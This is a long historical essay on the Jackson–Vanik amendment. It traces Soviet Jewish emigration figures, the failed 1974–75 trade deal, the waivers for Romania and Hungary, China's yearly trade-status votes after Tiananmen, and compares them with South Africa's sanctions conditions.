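The first evidence for blaming the public demand is Gromyko's letter, which he wrote in October, two months before the credit limit became law. On the same visit, Brezhnev and Gromyko took Kissinger aside to express their "total outrage" at Jackson. They objected to being described in public as having yielded to American pressure on a domestic matter, and complained that this was hurting their relations with the Arabs. The formal refusal in January was based on non-interference and the political conditions attached to trade. As Kissinger presented it, the refusal did not single out the ceiling on loans.

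But the Soviet government kept quiet about Gromyko's letter for more than seven weeks. It could have ended the bargain in October by publishing the letter, but it waited until the bank bill was nearly finished. Its ambassador then complained first and most specifically about credits. Kissinger told reporters that the credit ceiling was "undoubtedly an important factor". He suggested that Soviet leaders had weighed what they could gain from trade against the intrusion into their domestic affairs.

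He had told Ford much the same in private on 6 January, before the refusal arrived. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, in the *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, he thought the deal might have worked if Jackson "hadn't gloated", but that the bank bill "piled on top" made it too much. He said the Soviet Union would be worse off on credits and "only marginally better in trade".

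Kissinger is not a neutral witness, because blaming Congress suited him. At the same meeting he said that the administration would be better off if the deal failed, since the Soviet Union could never live up to the two letters, and that he regretted negotiating with Jackson at all. Still, his private explanation matched his public one, and Dobrynin's complaints in December support the part about credits.

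One piece of evidence suggests that better credit terms might not have been enough. According to Dobrynin (1975), in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, Kissinger told him after the refusal that Jackson had sent an aide to suggest raising the credit ceiling from $300 million to $1 billion. Kissinger had replied that this might not satisfy the Soviet Union while the rest of the law stood, and Dobrynin confirmed it. But an ambassador has little reason to accept a first offer, and $1 billion was still only an eighth of what his government had reportedly hoped for.

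The agreement probably failed because of both causes together. In terms of the earlier worked example, publicity made the concession harder to accept, while the credit limit reduced the benefit offered in return. Soviet leaders might have tolerated Jackson's victory speeches in exchange for billions in loans, or accepted a small loan programme without the publicity about emigration. Congress combined the publicity with the small loans, though no single legislator had designed that package, since Jackson and Stevenson had worked on different bills. The case fits well with Putnam's warning about letting each group set the terms on its own issue.

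There is less evidence for other explanations. An unnamed senator told JTA in January that a struggle inside the Kremlin might have changed the Soviet position, but Kissinger said he had no evidence of one. The eighteen-month trial probably mattered, because it made the tariff benefit less secure than the 1972 agreement had promised.

### The argument over method

Kissinger's main objection to the amendment was that it made the demand in public. He told reporters that the United States had favoured the widest possible emigration and had said so privately, "and, for a time, not ineffectively". On this view, a proud government can let people emigrate as long as nobody announces that it gave in. He also wanted trade to build ties that would give Soviet leaders more reasons to keep the peace. In JTA's *Kissinger Congress Approval of Trade Act, Ex-Im Bank Law Showed It Didn't*, he charges that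 Congress gave up its economic leverage while other industrial countries stepped in with credit and technology. He also blamed the law for a sharp fall in emigration.

Jackson thought private appeals were too easy to ignore. The diploma tax had appeared less than three months after Nixon's friendly summit in Moscow. A law would remain in force when diplomats moved on to other business. He cared especially about emigration because he thought a government whose people could leave would have to give them a life that made them want to stay. The loss of the agreement did not trouble him much. In JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*, he argued that Moscow had wanted "not so much of our trade, as our aid", in the form of subsidised loans, and that ordinary commerce might well grow without the agreement.

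Kissinger predicted that the Soviet government would behave well "for fear of strengthening Jackson," which suggests that quiet diplomacy had benefited from the senator's public threat. Judging by what he told Ford, though, Kissinger thought the threat had already worked by October 1974 and that Jackson then spoiled the result by celebrating it.

According to Soviet ambassador Dobrynin's record of a lunch on 15 January 1975, Kissinger and Vice President Rockefeller advised the Soviet government not to increase emigration for the time being. They reasoned that higher numbers would encourage the opponents of détente, while steady numbers would help the White House persuade Congress that trade and emigration were separate matters. If this account of a private conversation is accurate, would-be emigrants had no way to know that officials who said they shared Jackson's aims were asking Moscow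 to hold the numbers down.

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a leading dissident, urged Congress to pass the amendment in an open letter of September 1973, at considerable personal risk. He argued that quiet diplomacy could help only a few individuals in Moscow and some other cities. He said the amendment was not interference, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to leave one's country, and he thought the demand too modest to damage anyone's prestige. The anger of Brezhnev and Gromyko a year later suggests he was wrong about prestige.

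His larger argument was about security. Détente was just beginning, he wrote, and there could be no mutual trust without respect for international law. A few weeks earlier, he had told Western reporters that détente on Soviet terms, with no opening of Soviet society, would be dangerous because the world would face a heavily armed country that could hide what it was doing. Jackson applied the same idea on a small scale in his letter to Kissinger, writing that he expected the Soviet authorities to permit communication by telephone, telegraph and post so that outsiders could check whether they were keeping their word.

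Kissinger replied to such arguments that peace in the nuclear age had to come first for both powers. If a closed, heavily armed state is dangerous, that is also a reason to seek agreements with it before it opens up. The loss of the trade agreement did not settle this dispute, because both governments continued their talks on strategic arms. In his record, Dobrynin mentions a message from Brezhnev urging the Americans not to be discouraged about trade and to continue with everything else.

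## Did Jackson–Vanik increase Soviet emigration?

Most of the sharp fall in Soviet emigration that Kissinger blamed on the Trade Act came before Ford signed it in January 1975. About 34,800 Jews and their relatives left in 1973, 20,600 in 1974 and 13,200 in 1975. The number then rose to 51,400 in 1979 and fell below 1,000 in 1984, though the law's emigration condition had not changed.

The totals from 1970 onwards are sums of the figures by destination in Tolts (2021), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. The table's first two rows come from JTA's *Soviet Aliya Figures*, which counts only arrivals in Israel. This makes little difference because hardly anyone went elsewhere in those years.

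| Year | To Israel (thousands) | Elsewhere (thousands) | Total (thousands) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | |
| 1969 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | |
| 1970 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | |
| 1971 | 13.0 | 0.1 | 13.1 | Brezhnev relaxes emigration quotas |
| 1972 | 31.4 | 0.3 | 31.7 | Nixon visits Moscow; diploma tax begins |
| 1973 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 34.8 | Collection of the tax stops; war in the Middle East |
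| 1974 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 20.6 | Congress passes the trade bill in December |
| 1975 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 13.2 | Law takes effect; Soviet Union refuses its terms |
| 1976 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 | |
| 1977 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 16.8 | |
| 1978 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 28.9 | |
| 1979 | 17.3 | 34.1 | 51.4 | Invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 21.5 | |
| 1981 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 9.5 | |
| 1982 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | |
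| 1983 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| 1984 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| 1985 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Gorbachev takes office |
| 1986 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| 1987 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 | Washington summit and missile treaty |
| 1988 | 2.2 | 16.8 | 19.0 | |
| 1989 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 69.5 | |
| 1990 | 185.2 | 15.0 | 200.2 | First US waiver for the Soviet Union, in December |
| 1991 | 147.8 | 43.2 | 191.0 | Soviet Union dissolves |

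The last three rows are less exact than the rest. Through 1988, Tolts counts everyone who left on an Israeli visa, wherever they settled. From 1989, he combines separate counts for each main destination, and his American figure for 1991 includes only people whom one aid society helped.

Other counts differ, though not by enough to change the pattern. The National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group, put the 1973 total at 34,733 in JTA's *Jewish Emigration from the Soviet Union Sets New Record in 1979* and at 34,933 in JTA's *Some 29,000 Jews Left USSR in 1978, the Highest in Five Years*. For 1990, Heitman gives 201,300 in *Soviet Jewish Emigration at a Crossroads*, while the political scientist Robert Freedman gives 213,042 in *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Using arrivals in Israel to measure departures would be a more serious error. Emigration in 1979, then a record, would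 appear to be half that of 1973, because two-thirds of those who left in 1979 settled elsewhere, mostly in the United States.

### The threat and the diploma tax

The best evidence that American pressure changed Soviet policy dates from March 1973, almost two years before Jackson–Vanik became law. Jackson reintroduced his amendment in the Senate on 16 March. Four days later the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the diploma tax. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter by a former emigration activist, reprints part of the minutes of that meeting.

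Brezhnev, who was due in Washington that June, complained that the tax was getting in the way of the visit and giving Jackson something to rely on. He read out that it had raised about 4.4 million rubles from 912 people in 1972 and 1.6 million from 393 people in two months of 1973, and asked, "Why do we need this million?" Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, apologised for carrying out an earlier instruction late and said that collection had stopped on Monday. Brezhnev saw no need to repeal the decree, and he wanted nothing in writing because officials might blurt out that these were "tactical steps".

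The minutes also help explain why sources disagree about when the Soviet Union gave up the tax. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj 2005), a Congressional Research Service survey, dates this to late 1972. Andropov told the Politburo that he had let out two groups of 600 people without payment at that time. He had understood this as a one-time exception, and his officials went on charging others.

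Brezhnev was speaking privately to colleagues and had no reason to flatter Jackson, so his account of his motives deserves more trust than a public statement would. But the concession was narrow. It reversed a seven-month-old charge that most emigrants had never paid. At the same meeting, Premier Kosygin said they should not release people they didn't want to let go, and Brezhnev agreed that this included mid-level specialists as well as academicians.

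The threat may also have led Moscow to promise a certain level of emigration. In June 1973 an Israeli official said that Moscow had told Washington it would keep emigration at 30,000 to 40,000 a year, according to JTA's *Israeli Leaders Believe Nixon-Brezhnev Talks Salutary for Soviet Jews*. The total stayed in that range in 1973 and fell well below it in 1974. Shindler noted in *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate* (1976) that more than 30,000 people a year had left while the two governments were bargaining over détente. He thought the Soviet authorities had afterwards fixed the rate at about 14,000. If he was right, the prospect of a deal did more to raise emigration than the law that followed.

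### Three explanations

Supporters of Jackson–Vanik see it as a standing incentive that led the Soviet Union to let people emigrate when it wanted the trade benefits badly enough. Freedman argues that emigration soared whenever Moscow sought trade and other benefits from the United States, as in 1978–79 and 1989–91.

Western scholars more often tied emigration to the general state of US–Soviet relations, a view critics have called the barometer thesis. After tracing the ups and downs of the previous two decades, JTA adopted this view in December 1987, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Washington.

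A third view is that Soviet leaders set emigration levels mainly for domestic reasons. They worried about losing trained people, about unrest, and about the example that departures set for everyone else. They also had reasons to let some people go. Planners could more easily spare the early emigrants. According to The Forward, a 1973 KGB study found that only 13 percent of them had been to college, and that the largest numbers came from places such as Georgia and the Baltic republics rather than the big cities.

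All three explanations concern the supply of exit visas. The yearly totals also depended on how many people wanted to leave, and that changed too.

### The fall of 1974 and 1975

The barometer thesis explains the start of the decline poorly. Nixon visited Moscow again in the summer of 1974 and Ford met Brezhnev that November, yet emigration fell by about 40 percent that year. Jackson–Vanik could not yet be used to reward or punish anyone, although its supporters and critics can both argue that the fight over it affected Soviet decisions.

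Part of the fall may have come from emigrants' own choices. The October 1973 war made Israel more dangerous and poorer, and immigration from other countries fell too. Subtracting Soviet arrivals from total arrivals in Jewish Virtual Library's *Total Immigration to Israel from the Former Soviet Union* leaves about 21,400 non-Soviet immigrants in 1973 and 11,500 in 1975, a drop of 46 percent. Soviet arrivals fell by 75 percent. Over the same period, the number of Soviet emigrants who settled elsewhere more than tripled, from 1,500 to 4,900, even though they also left on Israeli visas.

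The Soviet authorities were still turning down many applicants, so the fall in emigration does not mean that Soviet Jews had simply lost interest in leaving. But emigration began to fall before Congress passed the law, not afterward as Kissinger claimed, and his account leaves out the war.

### The rise to 1979 and the long low

The main objection to the barometer thesis, which holds that emigration rose and fell with US–Soviet relations, is that emigration more than tripled between 1976 and 1979 while relations were getting worse. A defender could reply that Soviet leaders were trying to rescue the relationship, and especially the strategic arms treaty that Brezhnev and President Carter signed in June 1979. But if both good and bad relations raise emigration, the thesis is compatible with any emigration figure.

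Freedman's version fits better here because it depends on what Moscow wanted rather than on how friendly the two governments were. In 1979 the total came within 9,000 of the 60,000 visas Jackson had once demanded, but the Soviet Union still got no waiver, while China got one that October. A standing incentive works only if the other government believes it will receive the reward, and Soviet leaders had little reason to believe that afterward.

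According to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, the National Conference on Soviet Jewry concluded that Soviet leaders had decided to cut emigration in the summer of 1979, before the quarrel over Afghanistan that many people blamed for the drop in 1980. The group inferred this from the number of departures, which ran at about 4,000 a month until the later part of 1979 and then declined steadily. It had no Soviet document to prove that such a decision was made. If the group was right, the invasion in December may explain why emigration stayed low, but not why it began to fall.

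The worst years for emigration, 1982 to 1986, fit the barometer thesis well at first. But only about 1,000 people left in 1985 and again in 1986, even though Reagan and Gorbachev held summits in November 1985 and October 1986. These low numbers also count against the idea that Gorbachev allowed more emigration as soon as he took office. The National Conference reported in JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* that the emigration decree his government issued in November 1986 looked liberal but tightened the restrictions.

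### The surge from 1987

Emigration rose about ninefold in 1987 and reached 200,000 in 1990. Jackson–Vanik did not change during that time, so it cannot by itself explain the increase, although it may have mattered more once the Soviet government began to want Western trade and credit.

Relations were warming at the same time. In April 1987 the two foreign ministries set up groups under deputy ministers to work on individual humanitarian cases, according to the Wende Museum's *The Emigration Process from 1987 to 1989*. Reagan promised to put emigration high on the agenda at the December summit, where he and Gorbachev signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He seems to have pursued emigration alongside arms control rather than linking the two, since he did not make the treaty depend on a set number of visas.

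Other observers credited domestic reform. Officials of the Intergovernmental Committee for Migration attributed the 1987 increase to Gorbachev's liberalised emigration policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8,011 Soviet Jews Left in 1987, Most Since 1981, Panel Reports*. This explanation is hard to separate from the barometer thesis in these years, because Gorbachev was changing both foreign and domestic policy.

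The domestic explanation is by far the strongest for 1990 and 1991. Heitman, a historian at Colorado State University, argued that Gorbachev's reforms made leaving easier and gave people new reasons to leave. Economic disarray, ethnic conflict and street-level antisemitism frightened many Jews who had never planned to emigrate. In 1989 the United States had limited Soviet immigration to 50,000 a year, so most of the Jews who left went to Israel.

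Jackson–Vanik may have had more effect at this stage on Soviet law than on the number of emigrants. The two governments signed a new trade agreement in June 1990, but President George H. W. Bush held it back from Congress until the Soviet legislature passed an emigration law in May 1991. The law was valuable because a written right to leave would make it harder for a later government to close the border quietly. But about 200,000 people had already left in 1990, before the law was passed.

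### Romania and Hungary

Two smaller Communist countries accepted the terms that the Soviet Union had refused. Romania received the first waiver under the law on 24 April 1975, and Hungary followed on 17 March 1978. Both then got ordinary tariffs, subject to yearly renewal.

Romania had to give assurances on emigration, and in practice American officials and legislators watched how many Jews and other minorities it allowed to leave. The clearest test came in late 1982, when Romania introduced its own education charge for emigrants, payable in foreign currency. Reagan announced in March 1983 that he would stop giving Romania ordinary tariff rates. With Jackson–Vanik in force and those rates at stake, Romania agreed within months not to collect the charge.

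The law's overall effect on Romanian emigration is harder to estimate, because West Germany also gave Romania an incentive by paying it to release ethnic Germans.

Hungary had less to concede because its government was already one of the more lenient in the Soviet bloc and few of its citizens applied to leave for good. Its yearly waiver mostly rewarded a policy it had already adopted. Pregelj found that members of Congress introduced eleven resolutions against Romania's waiver between 1975 and 1984 but only one against Hungary's, and that neither house passed any of them. In October 1989 Hungary became the first country a President found in full compliance.

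Romania's arrangement broke down over matters the law did not mention. Christianity Today's *Romania Could Lose Its Trade Status because of Rights Abuses* reports that by 1987 the Senate was considering suspending Romania's trade status for at least six months over its treatment of ethnic minorities and religious believers, including the bulldozing of churches. The White House (1987) renewed the status that June but called the decision "exceptionally difficult".

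Early in 1988, Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead told Romanian leader Nicolae Ceausescu that Washington was unhappy with his human-rights policies. Ceausescu replied, in effect, that the Americans should stop meddling, by Whitehead's account in a press report reprinted in Against Child Trafficking's *Romania Renounces Most-Favored-Nation Status*. About three weeks later, Romania gave up its most-favored-nation trade status. American officials thought it was reacting to their criticism and to threats from Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Ceausescu may have preferred to give up the status rather than have Congress take it away.

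Giving up most-favored-nation status was expensive for Romania, because US duties on its goods would rise from 3 or 4 percent to as much as 40 percent. Heritage Foundation's *Romania Breaks Its Bargain with the U.S. on Trade Favors*, which argued for ending the arrangement, reported that in one year of the mid-1980s Romania sold the United States $928 million worth of goods and bought only $203 million worth. Romania still promised to keep allowing emigration for family reunification "without relation to economic ties", as the State Department put it in JTA's *Romania Won't Seek MFN Status but Says Emigration to Continue*.

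The same law forced Romania to retreat on the education charge in 1983 but failed to protect its churches and minorities five years later. A government can satisfy a demand for exit visas without changing how it treats the people who stay. Once Congress began to ask for more than the law required, Romania also had less reason to expect that keeping the original bargain would preserve its trade status.

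### Inference without a control case

There is no good comparison for estimating how Jackson–Vanik affected Soviet emigration after 1975. Romania and Hungary differed from the Soviet Union partly in their willingness to accept the law's terms. Soviet Germans and Armenians also emigrated in these years, but the law covered all Soviet citizens, so they are not a control group. Any estimate of how many people the law "freed" therefore depends on a guess about what Soviet leaders would have done without it.

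Jackson–Vanik did not permanently end large-scale Soviet emigration, since the record year of 1979 came four years after it took effect. Nor was it enough to keep emigration high, since there were only 900 departures in 1984. Evidence about decisions is more useful than yearly totals for judging the law's effect within those limits. The Soviet Union in 1973 and Romania in 1983 both retreated on their education charges soon after being threatened, and minutes record the Soviet leader's reasons. The argument that the law raised emigration in 1978–79 rests mostly on timing.

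### The participants' verdicts

Many refuseniks, people whom the Soviet authorities had refused permission to leave, supported the amendment at personal risk. In March 1973, 309 of them from six cities signed a letter in its favour. After Kissinger began to blame the law for their situation, seventy activists signed another. Their judgement deserves weight because they had more to lose from a mistake than any senator, but they may not have spoken for those who kept quiet. The Wende Museum chapter, written by an activist, concedes that the Soviet government made emigration harder after the law passed, but blames Stevenson's credit limit.

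In 1987 Soviet Ambassador Yuri Dubinin told American journalists that more than 100 Jews with exit visas had changed their minds about leaving that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy*. The claim suited a government that wanted the Soviet Union to look like a country people would choose to stay in.

American assessments of the law are linked to a later dispute over whether to lift it for Russia. Carnegie Council's *Jackson-Vanik* (2010) argues that the law at first did little or nothing for emigrants and that the thaw came with Gorbachev. The article calls for repeal and thanks both a US–Russian trade council and a Soviet Jewry organisation for their contributions. Richard Perle and Mark Talisman, who had drafted the amendment as congressional aides, defended it at a conference described in the Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations* (2010). Perle said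 that it had galvanised millions of Soviet citizens, and he opposed repeal even though he thought it no longer affected Russia. Sam Kliger, a former refusenik who worked for the American Jewish Committee, also called the law a human-rights victory, but he wanted Russia released from it because Russians could now leave freely.

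## How rights conditions are waived, renewed and lifted

Jackson–Vanik has no expiry date, which is why Kliger could call it a victory and still want Russia released from it. However freely its people travel, a country stays under the law until Congress passes an act releasing it. Until then, the President has two ways to keep tariffs on the country's goods at the ordinary level.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the president can certify in his twice-yearly reports that a country fully complies, and Congress can overturn that finding with a joint resolution on the December report. The president can instead renew the country's waiver each year. China had ordinary tariffs under a waiver from 1980 until the end of 2001, and most of the fights over renewal were about China.

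### The yearly cycle

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Procedure for Disapproving the Renewal of China's Most-Favored-Nation Status* (1996) sets out the timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 3 June | The President recommends renewal to Congress, having determined that it will substantially promote free emigration |
| From that day | Any member may introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, though the version sent to the President must come from the House |
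| After 30 days in committee | If the committee has not acted, a supporter of the resolution can move to bring it to the floor |
| 3 July | The renewal takes effect automatically for twelve months |
| By 31 August | Both houses must have passed the resolution and sent it to the President |
| By 31 August, or within 15 days of session after a veto message, whichever is later | Both houses must vote to override a veto |
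| 61st day after enactment | The waiver ends, and the lower tariffs with it |

If Congress does nothing, the waiver continues. Opponents of renewal also face a possible veto from the President who has just recommended it, so in practice they need two-thirds of both houses. Pregelj found that attempts to disapprove a waiver had "invariably" failed.

The same rules make it very easy to hold a debate. The committee cannot keep the resolution from the floor, nobody can filibuster it, and each house may debate it for up to twenty hours. Few other foreign policy subjects are guaranteed floor time every summer.

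Congress also prescribed the resolution's wording. It must state that Congress does not approve the extension for a named country, and members cannot add reasons or demands. Members angry about prisons, missile sales or lost factory jobs could therefore all vote for the same resolution without mentioning emigration. A bill that listed conditions had to go through the ordinary procedure, with no guarantee of a vote.

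### Congress after Tiananmen

Emigration was never the main American complaint about China. Jimmy Carter said that when he raised the issue with Deng Xiaoping in 1979, Deng offered to send him ten million people. Congress let the waiver continue through the 1980s with little dispute.

On the night of 3 June 1989 the Chinese army began clearing protesters from around Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more. That date was also the deadline for that year's renewal, so in every later year the President had to recommend ordinary tariffs for China around the anniversary of the killings.

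President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales, and Congress added penalties, including a bar on nuclear cooperation, but Bush kept China's trade status. From then on, Congress considered "two diametrically opposed types of action" (Pregelj 2001, *Most-Favored-Nation Status of the People's Republic of China*). Some members wanted to remove the status or attach conditions to it, and others wanted to make it secure.

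| Year | House vote on disapproval | Bills setting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Passed, 247–174 | House passed one, 384–30; the Senate did not act |
| 1991 | Passed, 223–204 | Both houses passed one; Bush vetoed it in March 1992; House overrode, 357–61; Senate fell short, 60–38 |
| 1992 | Passed, 258–135 | Both houses passed another; Bush vetoed it; House overrode, 345–74; Senate fell short, 59–40 |
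| 1993 | Failed, 105–318 | Clinton set conditions by executive order |
| 1994 | Failed, 75–356 | |
| 1995 | Set aside, 321–107 | |
| 1996 | Failed, 141–286 | |
| 1997 | Failed, 173–259 | |
| 1998 | Failed, 166–264 | |
| 1999 | Failed, 170–260 | |
| 2000 | Failed, 147–281 | |
| 2001 | Failed, 169–259 | |

The Senate never passed a disapproval resolution. In March 1992 it came within six votes of forcing conditions on Bush.

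These numbers probably overstate how many members wanted to end ordinary trade with China. Voting against renewal carried little risk while everyone expected Bush to block the measure. House votes against renewal fell from 258 in 1992 to 105 in 1993, after a Democratic president had taken office and set his own conditions. They fell again in 1994, after he had dropped those conditions. Some Democrats had presumably opposed renewal as much because of Bush as because of China.

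### Clinton's conditions

In the 1992 campaign, Bill Clinton accused Bush of indulging the Chinese leadership. Once in office, he persuaded the two leading Democrats on the issue, Representative Nancy Pelosi and Senator George Mitchell, to accept an executive order instead of a law. The order, signed on 28 May 1993, left China's trade status unchanged for a year and set the grounds on which Secretary of State Warren Christopher could recommend another renewal in 1994.

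Two conditions were strict. Renewal had to promote free emigration, as Jackson–Vanik already required, and China had to comply with a 1992 agreement on keeping goods made by prisoners out of the United States. Christopher also had to judge whether China had made "overall, significant progress" on five other matters:

- taking steps to adhere to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights;
- releasing, and accounting for, people jailed for peacefully expressing political or religious beliefs;
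- treating prisoners humanely, for example by letting outside organisations visit prisons;
- protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage;
- permitting international radio and television broadcasts into the country.

China made a little progress on several of these conditions. It settled the emigration cases the Americans had raised and signed an arrangement for inspecting prisons suspected of exporting goods. It opened talks with the Red Cross about prison visits but did not agree to any. In September 1993 it released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known political prisoner, about six months before the end of his sentence. The release came nine days before the International Olympic Committee voted on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Games, so it may have had little to do with Clinton's order.

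In February 1994 Wei met John Shattuck, the State Department's senior human-rights official, in Beijing. Police detained Wei soon afterwards and rounded up other dissidents as Christopher arrived for talks in March. Premier Li Peng told Christopher that China would never accept American ideas about human rights. The government had Wei in custody again by the time it released Wang Juntao and Chen Ziming on medical parole in April and May. Both men were serving thirteen-year sentences over the 1989 protests.

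Christopher reported that China had met the two strict conditions but had not made overall, significant progress on the rest. On 26 May 1994 Clinton renewed China's trade status anyway and announced that he would delink it from human rights, so future renewals would no longer depend on China's rights record. He banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition, a small share of the trade, and promised to keep pressing Beijing on human rights by other means.

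Clinton could have told Christopher to find that the progress was good enough. By admitting that it was not, he kept the record accurate, but he also showed other governments that they could keep a benefit without meeting the American conditions for it.

### Why the threat failed

The Chinese leaders had good reason to doubt that Clinton would carry out his threat, because an executive order binds officials only until the president changes his mind. His order was the kind of public promise that changes little in the earlier worked example. A statute might have removed the option of backing down, but Pelosi and Mitchell had given up the statute in return for the order.

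American business gave Clinton a strong motive to back down. The United States bought about $31 billion of Chinese goods in 1993 and sold China about $9 billion. Hundreds of companies and trade associations lobbied for renewal, and aircraft makers and wheat farmers could point to the orders they would lose if China retaliated. The worked example assumed that a trade deal was worth little to the democracy, so it would lose little by refusing one. By 1994 this was no longer true of trade with China, at least for the businesses lobbying the White House.

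Clinton's government was divided as well. While Christopher demanded progress, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the president's economic advisers made it known that they wanted the status renewed, and Beijing could read about this in American newspapers. Under Bush, the division had been between a Democratic Congress that wanted conditions and a Republican president who vetoed them, but the effect on Beijing was similar.

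The penalty was also too big to use. Revoking ordinary tariffs would have hit nearly all Chinese exports, including those of private firms in the south and of traders in Hong Kong, whose British governor lobbied for renewal. Clinton's order included no smaller penalty for partial failure. In the spring of 1994 he also wanted China's help in a confrontation over North Korea's nuclear programme, and this shared danger gave him a reason to drop the rights condition.

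Better tactics might still have failed. The Chinese leaders had watched Communist governments fall across Europe, and they could not free organised opponents without risking their own hold on power. The exit visas demanded of Brezhnev had been a much smaller concession.

### The prisoners released around renewal dates

Defenders of the yearly review reply that it got particular people out of prison. In May 1990, two weeks before Bush had to decide, China announced the release of 211 people detained over the protests. In June it let the physicist Fang Lizhi leave the American embassy, where he had sheltered for a year, and go abroad. Two days before Clinton's order, it paroled Xu Wenli, who had been jailed since 1981 for his part in an earlier democracy movement. It released Wang and Chen in the last weeks before the 1994 decision.

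The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the people concerned did benefit. Events after delinking also support the argument. The authorities sent Chen back to prison in 1995, sentenced Wei to fourteen years that December, and gave the student leader Wang Dan eleven years in 1996. In its report for 1996, the State Department said it knew of no dissidents still active in China.

But China released Wei Jingsheng into exile in November 1997, shortly after President Jiang Zemin visited Washington, and Wang Dan in April 1998, shortly before Clinton visited Beijing. Neither summit depended on a release, so raising human rights alongside other business, without making them a condition, could apparently free well-known prisoners too. The comparison is imperfect because the House still voted on China's tariffs every year.

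The releases also support the worry that a ruler can benefit more than once from freeing the same prisoner. China freed Wei in 1993, arrested him again in 1994 and freed him in 1997, and each release earned it some goodwill abroad. There is little sign that the review changed the laws or the courts that had put him in prison.

### Permanent status and the commission

The yearly vote ended because China was joining the World Trade Organization, whose members must grant one another ordinary tariff rates without conditions. Requiring a yearly waiver would have broken that rule. If Congress had kept the waiver, China could still have joined, but the United States might have had no claim to the market openings China had promised.

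The House passed a bill for permanent normal trade relations with China on 24 May 2000 by 237 to 197. The trade unions and nearly two-thirds of House Democrats opposed it. The Senate passed it in September by 83 to 15. The yearly procedure continued because, as the Congressional Research Service (2001) noted, the permanent status could not take effect until China had joined the World Trade Organization. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 106-755* covers a resolution to disapprove normal trade status for China, which Dana Rohrabacher of California introduced on 23 June 2000, a month after the House voted to make that status permanent. The issue came up again in 2001. China joined in December 2001, and the permanent status began on 1 January 2002.

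Chinese critics of the government disagreed about the change. Wei, by then in exile, wanted Congress to keep the yearly review. Bao Tong, a former senior official jailed after Tiananmen and still under surveillance in Beijing, supported permanent status.

To win over doubtful members, the sponsors added a monitoring body, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. It has nine senators, nine representatives and up to five officials chosen by the President. It holds hearings, keeps a database of political prisoners and publishes a yearly report with recommendations. It cannot change tariffs, impose sanctions or delay agreements.

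Congress gave up the power to end China's trade status and got a permanent source of information in the commission, which has been of some use. The commission published research on forced labour in Xinjiang in 2020, and its leading members sponsored the 2021 law that presumes goods from the region are made with forced labour and bars their import into the United States. But Congress had to pass that law through the ordinary process, and nothing required it to hold a vote.

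### South Africa: a list of conditions

Congress enacted the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 over President Reagan's veto. The Act banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products, among other things. The House voted to override by 313 to 83 and the Senate by 78 to 21, with 31 Republican senators in favor. No later majority on China was large enough to override a veto in both chambers.

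The sanctions in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 did not need yearly renewal. They would end without a vote once the South African government had met five conditions. The President could suspend them sooner if the government had freed the political prisoners and met three of the other four conditions, and if he found substantial progress towards ending apartheid. Congress then had thirty days to block the suspension by joint resolution.

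On 10 July 1991 President Bush announced that South Africa had met all five.

| Condition | Position in July 1991 |
|---|---|
| Free Nelson Mandela and everyone persecuted for political beliefs or unduly held without trial | Mandela had been free since February 1990; the African National Congress (ANC), his movement, said that hundreds of political prisoners remained |
| End the state of emergency and free those held under it | The government had lifted it in stages during 1990 |
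| Legalise democratic parties and let people of all races take part in politics | The ANC and other parties were legal; black South Africans still could not vote in national elections |
| Repeal the laws that classified people by race and segregated where they lived | Parliament had repealed both in June 1991; people already classified kept their classification for the time being |
| Agree to negotiate with representatives of the black majority | Preliminary talks had begun in May 1990; formal ones followed in December 1991 |

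South Africa had clearly met the second condition and the fifth, which required only an agreement to negotiate, and had met the fourth at least on paper. Whether it had met the first and third depends on how they are interpreted. On the first, the ANC counted people convicted of violent acts as prisoners of belief, but Bush's officials did not. The third did not mention the vote, though it is odd to call people free to take part in politics if they cannot vote.

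Bush's reading also had a practical advantage, because Congress could have objected if he had found only four of the five conditions met. Mandela thought the decision was premature and did not call for an end to sanctions until September 1993. South Africa held its first election open to all races in April 1994.

Even so, the list gave the South African government a set of actions with a known reward, which China never had. President de Klerk largely carried them out. How far American sanctions moved him is disputed, since foreign banks had already refused to renew their loans in 1985 and he faced revolt at home and the end of the Cold War abroad. The wording of the conditions cannot by itself explain the outcome. But a government that wants to comply needs to know what it must do, and a standard like "overall, significant progress" does not specify that.

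### Why Jackson–Vanik still covers Central Asia

In 2026 the emigration condition still applied to Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, none of which was an independent state when Congress passed it. All five receive ordinary tariffs temporarily. Caspian Post's *Why Congress Hasn’t Repealed the Jackson-Vanik Amendment for Central Asia* says they depend on yearly waivers, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023) reports that only Turkmenistan needs one. Presidents have certified Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan as compliant since 1997.

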